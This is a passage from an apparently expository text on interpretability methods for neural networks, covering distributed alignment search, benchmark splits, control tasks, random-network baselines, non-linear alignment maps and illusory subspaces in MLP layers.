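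The classifiers could not get new verbs right, because each verb has its own past tense and the right answer was never among the answers in training. Their accuracy was 0 percent. A swap avoids this problem because it copies whatever the source state contains, and DAS transferred the past tense of new verbs 92 percent of the time.

### The attributes that should not change

That 92 percent looks less impressive next to Huang and colleagues' Iso score, the share of swaps that leave the other attributes unchanged. If Tokyo's continent is swapped into Paris, for example, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". For the past-tense subspace, Iso was only 12 percent. The swap usually changed the verb's other attributes too, so it had probably replaced the whole verb rather than just its past tense.

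Iso is a fresh test for a subspace trained by ordinary DAS. The hypothesis predicts a good Iso score, but the search did not optimize for one, because the loss rewards changing the target attribute and does not penalize changing the others.

Huang and colleagues also introduce multi-task DAS, which adds this penalty. If $A$ is the target attribute and there are $n$ others, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A^* \neq A} \mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^*).$$

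The first term is the usual cross-entropy for the source's value of $A$. Each term in the sum is the cross-entropy for the base's value of another attribute, which the swap should leave alone. The results for new entities, again in percent, were:

| Entity type | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | Multi-task: Cause | Multi-task: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 73.0 | 51.3 | 57.1 | 89.8 |
| Nobel laureates | 36.6 | 74.3 | 34.0 | 87.6 |
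| Verbs | 52.3 | 51.3 | 8.8 | 90.2 |
| Physical objects | 38.1 | 84.0 | 33.9 | 88.0 |
| Occupations | 38.7 | 64.9 | 28.5 | 83.4 |

Iso rises in every row and Cause falls. Huang and colleagues rank methods by the average of the two, which increases from 56.5 to 60.1 over all entity types. But a swap that does nothing would get an Iso near 100 and a Cause near 0, averaging about 50. Multi-task DAS averages 49.5 on verbs. Its Cause score for the past tense of new verbs fell from 92 percent to 1 percent, so training had produced a subspace where swaps leave the other attributes alone because they change almost nothing. Readers need both scores to see this, since the average conceals it.

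A high Iso score is weaker evidence once Iso is part of the loss. The 89.8 percent score for cities shows that the training worked and generalizes to new cities, which rules out overfitting the sample. But the score is no longer independent evidence about overfitting the test, because the search selected the subspace for this property. A researcher could keep part of the test independent by leaving one attribute out of the loss. For example, she might train a country subspace to preserve language and latitude, then check whether it also preserves longitude.

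She would need to choose that attribute with care, because some attributes depend on others. A city's country determines its continent, and many time zones have names that begin with a continent, such as "America/Chicago". In one case, swapping the continent subspace found by DAS changed the time zone 62 percent of the time. Even a good continent subspace might do this. All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried also had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. They suggest that this may reflect how the network stores these facts, and not only a shortcoming of the methods.

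*RAVEL* is also unclear about how the site was chosen. Its main text describes evaluating every layer and reporting the highest score on the test data, but its appendix describes a search on the tuning data that selected layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for everything else. Picking the best of 32 layers on the test data would inflate the scores, and choosing the layer on the tuning data would avoid this.

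### A benchmark with a private test set

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), extends this kind of comparison to more tasks and models. Its tests for locating variables include the Mary and John task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, school science questions, and part of *RAVEL*.

Each task has a training set, a validation set for tuning, and a public test set, and most also have a private test set. The addition task has 34,400 training examples, 4,920 validation examples, and 1,000 examples in each test set. The color questions have only 110 training examples and 50 examples in each of the other sets. In the Mary and John task, Mueller and colleagues divided 43 templates, 166 names, 319 objects and 247 places into four groups, so that no two sets share a name or a template. Researchers upload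 their trained subspaces to a leaderboard, which scores them on the private set, so they can't tune their choices on the examples used for scoring.

The following are IIAs in percent for Llama-3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. The averages are over layers.

| Variable | DAS: average | DAS: best layer | Whole state: average | Whole state: best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option, color questions | 77 | 91 | 46 | 68 |
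| Position of the correct option, science questions | 74 | 84 | 47 | 72 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 83 | 53 | 62 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 64 | 47 | 53 |
| Carry in addition | 54 | 65 | 35 | 45 |

DAS scored highest in most of the benchmark's comparisons. This did not surprise Mueller and colleagues, since DAS was the only method they tried that learned its directions from the hypothesized algorithm. Its lead over whole-state patching is partly due to the design of the tests. Many require one variable to change while another stays the same, but copying the whole state changes both.

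The average scores are more trustworthy than the best-layer scores. Mueller and colleagues took the token position with the highest evaluation score in each layer and then reported the best layer, so they chose the site partly by using the evaluation data. With 50 test questions about colors, this selection could add several points to the reported score.

The results on the color questions also show that having many parameters per training example makes overfitting possible but not inevitable. Mueller and colleagues used about 300 examples to train a 16-dimensional subspace for the position of the correct option. In a state of 4,096 dimensions, such a subspace has 65,280 free parameters, more than 200 per example, yet it reached 91 percent on test questions in its best layer.

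A more ambitious test would freeze the subspace trained on the color questions and run it on the science questions. Mueller and colleagues trained a separate subspace for each task, but they propose the same algorithm for both, in which the network first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. The test would show whether the network uses the same variable for both tasks.

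DAS no longer leads on this benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used *MIB*'s tests. One team entered the part on locating variables, and its two methods made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear projections. Results from one team are limited evidence for ranking methods, and non-linear maps may generalize poorly, since some have failed on names absent from training.

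### A search that failed its held-out test

The search for a carry in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* is a useful case because its data splits are careful and its result is negative. The study follows the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3 through three stages of post-training, but it searches for the carry only after the first (supervised fine-tuning on example answers) and the last (the final round of reinforcement learning). The model writes out its working for addition problems, and the swap should make it continue as if a carry had appeared or disappeared.

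In 1247 + 2135 = 3382, for example, the ones column passes a carry to the tens column. Without that carry, only the tens digit would change, and the answer would be 3372. The study uses only four-digit problems in which changing the carry changes exactly one digit of the answer. IIA counts a swap as a success only if the whole answer is as predicted, so a swap that does nothing scores zero.

The search used 1,024 pairs for training. It screened four layers, each at two places in the written working, and then compared three random seeds on 256 tuning pairs. At both stages the best candidate was in layer 7, just before the model computes the column in question. The study ran the 64 held-out pairs only after freezing this choice.

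| Measure | After fine-tuning | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|
| IIA on tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| IIA on held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Held-out pairs in which the target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| Held-out pairs in which all other digits stayed the same | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The two held-out IIAs correspond to 1 and 8 successes out of 64. With so few pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 12.5 percent score runs from about 6 to 23 percent, so the apparent improvement over the tuning score could be chance. Still, the score did not clearly drop, which suggests that picking the best seed on the tuning pairs did not inflate it much. In the fine-tuned model, the swap disturbed digits it should have left alone in more than a third of the pairs, but almost never changed the digit it was meant to change.

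Because the study does not report IIA on the training pairs, the low tuning scores could mean either that the search overfitted those pairs or that it never found a subspace that worked.

A failure to find anything seems more likely. Makelov and colleagues could not get a strong effect from two names in layers without a general solution, even on the training data. The carry study also tried copying whole states at eight token positions in layer 27, and in 64 pairs this never produced the complete predicted answer. Neither comparison is close, though, because the carry subspaces had about four million free parameters, against a few thousand at most for Makelov and colleagues' directions, and the whole-state patches were 20 layers later than the subspaces. Reporting IIA on the training pairs would have settled the question with almost no extra work.

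The failure on held-out pairs shows that these particular subspaces do not control the carry, but the network may still represent it. Linear classifiers could read the incoming carry at the end of the prompt with 71 percent accuracy in the fine-tuned model and 74 percent in the final one, compared with 57 percent for always guessing the more common value. The network may spread the carry over many tokens or encode it non-linearly, or the search may have covered the wrong places.

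### Shortcuts that work on every example

Mueller and colleagues found the opposite problem, a carry subspace that seemed to work. They first tested Llama-3.1 on matched pairs that differed as little as possible apart from the carry. DAS appeared to locate the carry at the last token, in the middle layers.

One such pair has the base 17 + 75 = 92 and the source 11 + 71 = 82. The base has a carry from the ones column and the source has none. If the subspace holds the carry, copying it from the source should change the answer from 92 to 82. If the subspace instead holds the tens digit of the answer, copying it replaces the 9 with an 8, and the answer is again 82. The two accounts predict the same answer for every pair made this way, so testing on thousands of new matched pairs would not have distinguished them.

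The two predictions differ when the source is an unrelated problem, such as 30 + 47 = 77. This source has no carry either, so the hypothesis still predicts 82, but copying the tens digit gives 72. The subspace failed completely on randomly chosen pairs like this one, and Mueller and colleagues concluded that it had probably held the tens digit all along.

The researcher needed pairs on which a rival explanation predicts a different answer, so more data of the same kind did not help. She had to think of that explanation before she could construct the pairs. It is good practice to list the variables that correlate with the target in the training pairs and to build a test set that separates each one from the target.

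Held-out data may not reveal that a search has overfitted the test. If the swap works through a route that the network does not normally use, and does so whatever the names, template or task, it will succeed on any split, and a larger test set will only make the success look more certain. Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this sort in the layer 8 MLP. It shifted the output as predicted on test sentences with new names, objects and places in a new template, although they argue that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. Swapping a learned subspace also tends to have a larger effect than swapping the whole state at the same site, even on held-out data.

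## Control tasks, untrained networks and the flexibility of the map

A researcher can find out how much of a score comes from the search itself by repeating the search where there is nothing to find. She can replace the labels with arbitrary ones, or keep the labels and search an untrained network, whose weights are still random. If the search scores almost as well on these controls, a high score on the real problem is weak evidence. Both controls come from work on probes, classifiers that read information out of a network's activations without changing them.

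### Control tasks for probes

By 2019, probes could predict many grammatical properties of words from a language model's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether the activations encoded these properties or the probe had simply learned the task from its training labels.

Hewitt and Liang's control task has the same inputs and possible outputs as the real task, but random answers. In part-of-speech tagging there are 45 tags, such as singular noun or adverb. Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed in all sentences. If "cat" is assigned the adverb tag, the probe has to label it an adverb every time. Grammar doesn't help, so the probe can only recognize each word and memorize its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

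These are the results, in percent, for three probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any labels, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is poor evidence about what ELMo represents. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point and nearly quadrupled selectivity. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting the sample, did not reliably improve selectivity. A method can generalize well to new sentences and still be flexible enough to learn arbitrary labels.

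The control score also depends on the activations, so it can't be a pure measure of the method's flexibility. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which makes memorizing easier. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially for all three methods when an untrained model replaced the trained one.

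*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the control task. The best possible solution to the task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training data and guesses the most common tag for unknown words. This is because the task gives every word a single fixed tag, even a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb in English. So the control measures one kind of flexibility, the ability to memorize words, and a method could be poor at that but flexible in some other way.

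### Arbitrary labels for interventions

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, extended control tasks from probes to interventions. They built 29 tasks from pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature and need different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". They compared seven ways of choosing a single direction to swap, including DAS and the weights of a linear probe, using 400 training examples and 100 test examples for each site. They tested Pythia models, a family of language models trained on the same data, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

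Arora and colleagues measured the effect of a swap as a log odds ratio. Suppose the base sentence is the singular one, and the network gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.1. After the swap, it gives "is" 0.1 and "are" 0.8. The odds of "is" against "are" have fallen from 8 to 1/8, a factor of 64, so the swap scores the natural logarithm of 64, or about 4.2. A swap that does nothing scores 0. For each layer, they took the word position with the largest average effect, then averaged over layers.

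One task is to continue "John walked because" with "he" and "Jane walked because" with "she". In the control version, the right answers are "dog" for John and "give" for Jane. DAS then has to find a direction in the network's activations such that replacing the Jane sentence's value along it with the John sentence's value makes the network continue the Jane sentence with "dog".

Selectivity is again the real effect minus the control effect, but the order of the steps matters. Suppose a direction at one word position has an effect of 10 on the real labels and 7 on the arbitrary ones, while at another position the two effects are 8 and 3. The selectivities are 3 and 5. This layer contributes its largest effect, 10, to the average effect and its largest selectivity, 5, to the average selectivity, and these values come from different positions. Readers therefore can't recover the control score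 by subtracting the published average selectivity from the published average effect.

| Model size | DAS: effect | DAS: selectivity | Probe: effect | Probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 2.93 | 3.13 | 3.27 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.34 | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 |

In the largest model, the effect of DAS is almost three times that of the probe, but its selectivity is a third lower. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the network's outputs during training.

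The control task shows how much DAS can gain by training through the output, but it hardly tests the probe. The probe only learns to tell the two classes apart. Renaming "he" and "she" as "dog" and "give" doesn't change the classes, so the probe should find the same direction in both versions, and there is no reason to expect that direction to favor "dog". The probe's control effect should therefore be near zero in any network.

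In this control, the network's states really do differ between John and Jane, because Arora and colleagues kept the two classes intact, whereas Hewitt and Liang gave each word its own arbitrary tag. Only the connection to "dog" and "give" is arbitrary. In terms of mutual manipulability, the top-down half of the test already holds, so the search has to satisfy only the bottom-up half.

The control is still useful for distinguishing between results, such as those for two tasks in the smallest model. In the first task, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The guard behind the managers", and it is right 77 percent of the time. DAS has an effect of 3.47 and a selectivity of 2.62. In the second, the model chooses between "ever" and "never" after "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has", and it is right only 38 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.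 DAS has a larger effect here, 5.50, but a selectivity of only 1.13. A researcher who looked only at the effect would have more confidence in a mechanism for the task that the model can't do.

Selectivity does not measure how much of an effect is real. If a direction carries the number of the noun and has an effect of 8, all of that effect may come from the network's own computation, even if the same search could have forced an effect of 3 with arbitrary labels. The control score measures what the search could have achieved without a real connection, which may have nothing to do with how it achieved this result.

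### Untrained networks

For two of their tasks, Arora and colleagues repeated the search on versions of the 1-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training. DAS found effects in all of them, including the one saved before training began. They note that Wu and colleagues had already found substantial effects in an untrained network with a variant of DAS.

An untrained network has learned no grammar, but it still computes a function. Different inputs still produce different states, and changing the state still changes the output. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let $g$ be the gradient of the logit difference, which points in the direction that raises it fastest. As long as the network is close to linear for changes of this size, swapping along a direction $v$ of length 1 changes the logit difference by

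$$(v \cdot \delta)(v \cdot g).$$

The first factor is how far the swap moves the state, and the second is how strongly the output responds. Gradient descent can choose $v$ to make the product large. The best choice lies halfway between $\delta$ and $g$, and if $\theta$ is the angle between them, the change is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert\,(1 + \cos\theta).$$

This is why the best angle for the two-neuron network was 32.5 degrees, halfway between 20 and 45. There $\delta$ has length 1, $g$ has length 1.41, and $\theta$ is 25 degrees, so the formula gives a change of 1.35. Adding the base's sum of 0.60 gives the 1.95 in the earlier table.

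If $\delta$ and $g$ point the same way, the change is $\lVert\delta\rVert\lVert g\rVert$. If they are at right angles, so that the difference between the inputs does not affect the answer, the best direction still produces half that change. Two unrelated directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are usually close to a right angle, so using an untrained network does not make the search much harder, at least for a single pair of inputs.

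One direction has to work for many pairs, which is harder than fitting a single pair. But the sentences in *CausalGym* come from templates with a limited set of words, so the new sentences in the test set mostly reuse words from the training set. A direction that happens to sort the training words into two classes will sort the same words in the test sentences, which is probably why the effects in untrained networks carry over to held-out data.

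Makelov and colleagues replaced only the weights of one MLP layer in GPT-2 small with random matrices, then searched that layer's activations for a direction that would carry the position signal in the Mary and John task. They found one with a stronger effect than the direction in the trained MLP. This control is closer to the question researchers usually have, because the heads that write the signal and the name movers that read it still work. Since the randomized MLP had learned nothing, finding such a direction is not evidence that an MLP has learned to carry the signal.

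### Testing against many random networks

One untrained network gives only one score for comparison, and another random initialization might have given a different one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the scan that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

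To apply the test, a researcher draws $B$ random networks with the same architecture, runs the whole method on each, and counts how many score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

Suppose DAS reaches an IIA of 0.90 in the trained network, and 3 of 100 random networks reach at least 0.90. The p-value is then 4/101, or about 0.04. The test is valid for any number of random networks, but a small number limits how low the p-value can go. With 20 networks, the minimum is 1/21, just under 0.05.

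The paper tries this test on probes. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of BERT, but in no layer could their results be told apart from those on 100 randomly initialized copies of the network. For parts of speech, only the middle layers remained above the random ones. The other layers may well contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is available in the word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word at the input, and survives a pass through random layers. The test isolates the part that training added.

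In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model's representations of their names. To separate the contribution of the layers from that of the embeddings, the researchers randomized the layers but kept the trained embeddings. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in the coordinates, and this fell to 38 percent after the embeddings passed through the random layers. Probes on the trained network's final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers, so the trained layers add some information about geography, though less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

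What a researcher randomizes determines which rival explanation she can rule out:

| What is random | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| All the weights | The architecture and the search are enough to produce the score |
| One layer or component | The component need not have learned anything |
| Everything except the embeddings | The information was already in the input words |
| The labels | The search can produce whatever outputs it is trained on |

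The paper has no experiments with trained subspaces, for which the test would take much more computation. Each random network needs its own search, with the same choices as the original. If the researcher reports the best of 96 subspaces in the trained network, she also has to train 96 in every random network and take the best. With 20 random networks, that makes 1,920 training runs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that some controls, such as shuffled labels, need no new networks, but DAS requires a new search even for these.

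### Any algorithm can match any network

The alignment maps in DAS are rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. A map only has to be invertible, so that the researcher can re-describe a state, change one coordinate, and turn the result back into a state. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, the test becomes empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

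1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same state in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it, with no tie for first place.
4. The network is large enough to give every variable in the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, and still have a neuron to spare in each layer.
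5. The network solves the task.

The theorem states that if these conditions hold, any algorithm for the task can be aligned perfectly with the network. This means that under some alignment map, every interchange intervention gives the output the algorithm predicts, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100 percent. Two incompatible algorithms can therefore both align perfectly with the same network, each under its own map.

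The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that an untrained transformer with unlimited numerical precision almost surely satisfies the second. The third can fail in principle, because some language models have tokens that would not rank first for any state, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare.

### How the proof works

The shapes puzzle is a small example, with only 81 inputs, so by the second assumption a layer has exactly 81 natural states. We can number them from 1 to 81 and choose a map that sends state n to the point (n, n), so state 42 goes to (42, 42). The first coordinate will stand for the variable "the second pair matches", and the second is spare. Either coordinate identifies the input, so we can use its number to look up the variable's value in a table.

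If input 42 is the base and input 17 is the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (17, 42). No input produces this point, because the natural points all have two equal coordinates. The map has to turn the point back into a state before the network can continue, and the map's designer is free to choose which state. She works out what the algorithm would output given the second pair from input 17 and everything else from input 42. If the output is true, she picks any unused state from which the network outputs true. The third assumption guarantees that there is one.

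There are 81 × 81 = 6,561 points, of which 81 are natural, so she does this for the other 6,480. She gives each point a different state so that the map stays invertible. Every swap then gives the predicted answer. Natural states return to themselves, so the network behaves normally when nobody intervenes. The fifth assumption ensures that its answers are correct in that case too.

The full proof handles infinitely many inputs in the same way. There are only countably many possible swaps, and uncountably many states lead to each output, so the designer never runs out of states. The proof builds a map for each layer in turn and uses the spare coordinates to keep the information that later variables need.

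In the puzzle, the network only needs some states that lead to true and others that lead to false. The map contains the algorithm and the answer to every experiment anyone could run. Sutter and colleagues call the construction "a form of extreme overfitting". A rotation can't store answers this way, because it applies one linear rule to every state, so the designer can't choose a destination for each swap separately.

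### What trained maps can do

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. To test how close training comes to such a map, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a small reversible neural network, meaning one whose layers can all be inverted.

They began with hierarchical equality, the task from the first DAS experiments. With rotations, they saw the same pattern as Geiger and colleagues, in which IIA for the two equality hypotheses was much lower in the third layer. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. The finding that the comparisons are available only in the early part of the network therefore depends on restricting the map to rotations. In an untrained network, the most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80 percent in the first layer, where chance is about 50 percent.

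The exception was the hypothesis about the identity of the first object, for which IIA stayed around 50 percent with every kind of map. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a map exists but not that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues found signs that the information was present in the hidden states and suspect that their reversible network was too small to use it.

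The next experiment used the Mary and John task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesis had a single variable for the order of the names. Models with 160 million parameters or more learn the task, while those with 31 and 70 million don't. The non-linear map reached an IIA of 100 percent in untrained models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm with the two small trained models, though not as well. None of these models can do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the result is purely experimental.

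In the largest model, the map complexity needed for a high IIA changes during training. The model begins to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100 percent only later, and rotations came close to it only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's accuracy. We can therefore tell when the model learned the task from IIA under a rotation, but not from IIA under the eight-layer map.

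All these scores are from held-out sentences, so the maps had not simply memorized the training sentences. But when Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, IIA on the test set was low. The maps had apparently learned how to treat particular names, which also appeared in the ordinary held-out sentences.

### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. This blocks the construction in the proof, but it can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. Suppose two variables, $a$ and $b$, can each be 1 or −1. The network's first neuron holds $a$ and its second holds the product $ab$. Giving $b$ its source value while leaving $a$ alone requires setting the second neuron to the base's $a$ times the source's $b$. Copying that neuron from the source sets it to the source's $a$ times the source's $b$, which is wrong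 whenever the two inputs differ in $a$. No other single direction works for every pair, and copying both neurons replaces $a$. A researcher who tried only rotations would conclude that the network has no separate variable $b$. A non-linear map that multiplies the two neurons recovers it, since $a \times ab = b$.

Other cases that look non-linear are less of a problem. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models place the days of the week on a circle. A circle doesn't fit in a single direction, but swapping a two-dimensional subspace that contains it would copy the day correctly. The restriction to linear subspaces is therefore more limiting for studies that fix the dimension at 1, as *CausalGym* does.

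Restricting the map to be linear doesn't fully prevent overfitting. The searches in *CausalGym* and the randomized MLP both used single directions. Sutter and colleagues also found that rotations sometimes gave an IIA above the model's own accuracy, which they take as a sign that even a rotation may learn part of the task.

A researcher can instead allow complex maps but require them to work on new material. In the Mary and John task, the non-linear maps failed on new names. But this test can also reject a correct map. If the network stores something case by case, as it might store the past tenses of irregular verbs, a correct map may have to be learned case by case, and it will fail on verbs that were not in its training data. Passing the test is not conclusive either, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the trained MLP worked with new names in a new template.

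A researcher could also penalize complexity and prefer a simple map with a slightly lower score, but she would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. If a rotation reaches an IIA of 0.90 and an eight-layer map reaches 1.00, the theory of causal abstraction doesn't determine which is the better account. Researchers studying probes faced the same choice. They proposed several solutions, including control tasks and measures of how many bits it takes to describe the labels with a probe, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled the matter. A researcher who uses a penalty also assumes that the network's own encoding is simple. If it is complicated, the penalty may favor a simpler map that is wrong.

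Comparing maps across training seems more promising than any fixed penalty. In the 410-million-parameter model, a map that was simple enough to fail before training but succeeded afterwards must have relied on something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favors linear encoding in the Mary and John task, but say they can't justify it formally. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the variable is encoded linearly, and otherwise examining how the score changes with the complexity of the map.

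Another kind of reply questions the definition. Sutter and colleagues cite Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), who argue, in response to earlier criticisms, that whether such results count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. The theorem holds for the definition it uses, but a stricter definition of what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm could exclude maps that contain the answers, in which case the theorem would no longer apply.

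### Whether the network uses the site

Controls help a researcher estimate how often her search would find a passing candidate when there is no real part to find. Without that estimate, she can't tell whether a pass multiplies the odds that the candidate is a real part by 18 or, as in the less favorable case earlier, by only 1.1.

A high control score doesn't refute the original finding. Arora and colleagues compared DAS with a probe on two tasks in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. DAS consistently had larger effects, but both methods largely identified the same word positions as most important in each layer. The search may therefore explain much of the effects' size, but the pattern of positions is also supported by the probe, which was never trained on the network's output.

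A low control score also has limits. In a fully untrained network, no later component has learned to use the variable. A more worrying case is a trained network that carries the variable elsewhere but has later components that would respond if an intervention supplied it at the wrong site. A search could succeed at that site even if it failed in every untrained network. Randomizing only the component in question, as Makelov and colleagues did, comes closer to this case. But if the trained component does better than its random replacement, that shows only that training made a difference to the component. The network may still not use that component to produce the answer on natural inputs.

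An example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why no comparison with random networks can settle this. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal variables, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. One account of the network includes only A, another only B, and a third both. Switching off whatever an account leaves out never changes the output, so all three accounts get the same score, and any comparison with random networks gives them the same p-value. Their predictions differ when a researcher intervenes on A and B separately. If she sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the account with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the account with only A in the same way. These experiments on the network itself show that both variables affect the output.

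## Subspaces that work through a dormant pathway

The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small's layer 8 MLP passed a demanding held-out test, so overfitting the sample can't explain its success. Yet copying the MLP's entire state from source to base made the network slightly more confident in its original answer, so the whole layer lacked the effect that the direction had.

Makelov and colleagues explain this by treating the swapped direction as a mixture of two others. Activity along the first varies with the inputs but has no effect on the output. Activity along the second would change the output, but it barely varies on natural inputs. When a swap is made along the mixture, the variation in the first direction changes the activity along the second, and so changes the output. They call this an interpretability illusion because the output changes as though the swap had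 replaced a variable that the network uses.

### A network with three hidden neurons

Their smallest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input $x$, its three hidden neurons hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 .$$

The first neuron varies with the input but is causally disconnected from the output because its output weight is 0. The second neuron is dormant. It is 0 for every input, but changing its value would change the output. The third neuron carries the input to the output.

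Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the two states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). These are the results of five swaps:

| What the swap copies | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row shows the illusion. The direction is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, and the source minus the base is (4, 0, 4), which has a component of $4/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$ along $v$. Adding 2.83 times $v$ to the base moves each of the first two neurons by 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source's output, even though the swap did not change the neuron that carries the input.

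Copying neurons 1 and 2 together from the source has no effect, even though that swap includes the direction $v$. Neuron 2 is 0 on the source, so it stays dormant. The swap along $v$ works only because it sets the sum of the two neurons to its source value without setting each neuron individually, which adds part of the difference in neuron 1 to neuron 2.

The general calculation is short. Let $d$ be a disconnected direction and $m$ a dormant one, both of length 1 and at right angles, and let $\delta$ be the source state minus the base state. Since the inputs do not differ along $m$, a swap along $v = d\cos\alpha + m\sin\alpha$ moves the state along $m$ by

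$$(d \cdot \delta)\cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha .$$

The effect is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals half the difference between the inputs along $d$, consistent with the calculation for untrained networks. A search that rewards large effects will therefore tend toward equal mixtures.

Such a direction passes both halves of Craver's test, but each half depends on a different neuron. Changing the input changes the value along $v$ because of neuron 1, and changing the value along $v$ changes the output because of neuron 2. The direction fails the matching condition because neuron 2 is 0 for every input.

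### Why an MLP layer has room for this

In GPT-2 small, a matrix called $W_{\text{out}}$ projects an MLP layer's 3,072 hidden activations down to 768 numbers. A matrix of this shape has a nullspace of at least 2,304 dimensions, which it sends to zero. The hidden activations reach the rest of the network only through $W_{\text{out}}$, so changing them within the nullspace can't affect the output. The directions at right angles to the nullspace make up the rowspace.

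Suppose some heads write a signal into the residual stream, later heads read it, and an MLP between them plays no part. The MLP still takes the residual stream as input, so the signal will probably leave traces in its hidden activations. Makelov and colleagues tested this by adding or subtracting a random direction in the residual stream and training a classifier on the hidden activations to distinguish the two cases. The classifier was right 87 percent of the time when the vector was 1 percent as long as the original state, and 99.6 percent of the time when it was 10 percent as long. They also give evidence that classes of inputs remain separable within the nullspace, which supplies the disconnected direction.

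The dormant direction comes from $W_{\text{out}}$, which has full rank, so its outputs can point in any direction in the 768-dimensional space. For any signal that later heads read, some pattern of hidden activations would therefore write it, even if the MLP never produces that pattern on natural inputs.

Makelov and colleagues conclude that most MLPs lying between two communicating components should contain an illusory direction. They also found such a direction when the MLP weights were random, which supports this conclusion, since their argument depends only on the MLP's position in the network and a matrix of full rank. However, they demonstrated the illusion on only two tasks, so their claim about how common it is in practice remains a prediction.

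### Patching without the nullspace part

A researcher can test for a dormant pathway by splitting the learned direction into a nullspace part and a rowspace part, then patching again along the rowspace part alone. If that part is dormant, the source and base hardly differ along it, so the effect should mostly disappear. If the effect survives, the direction doesn't depend on disconnected variation.

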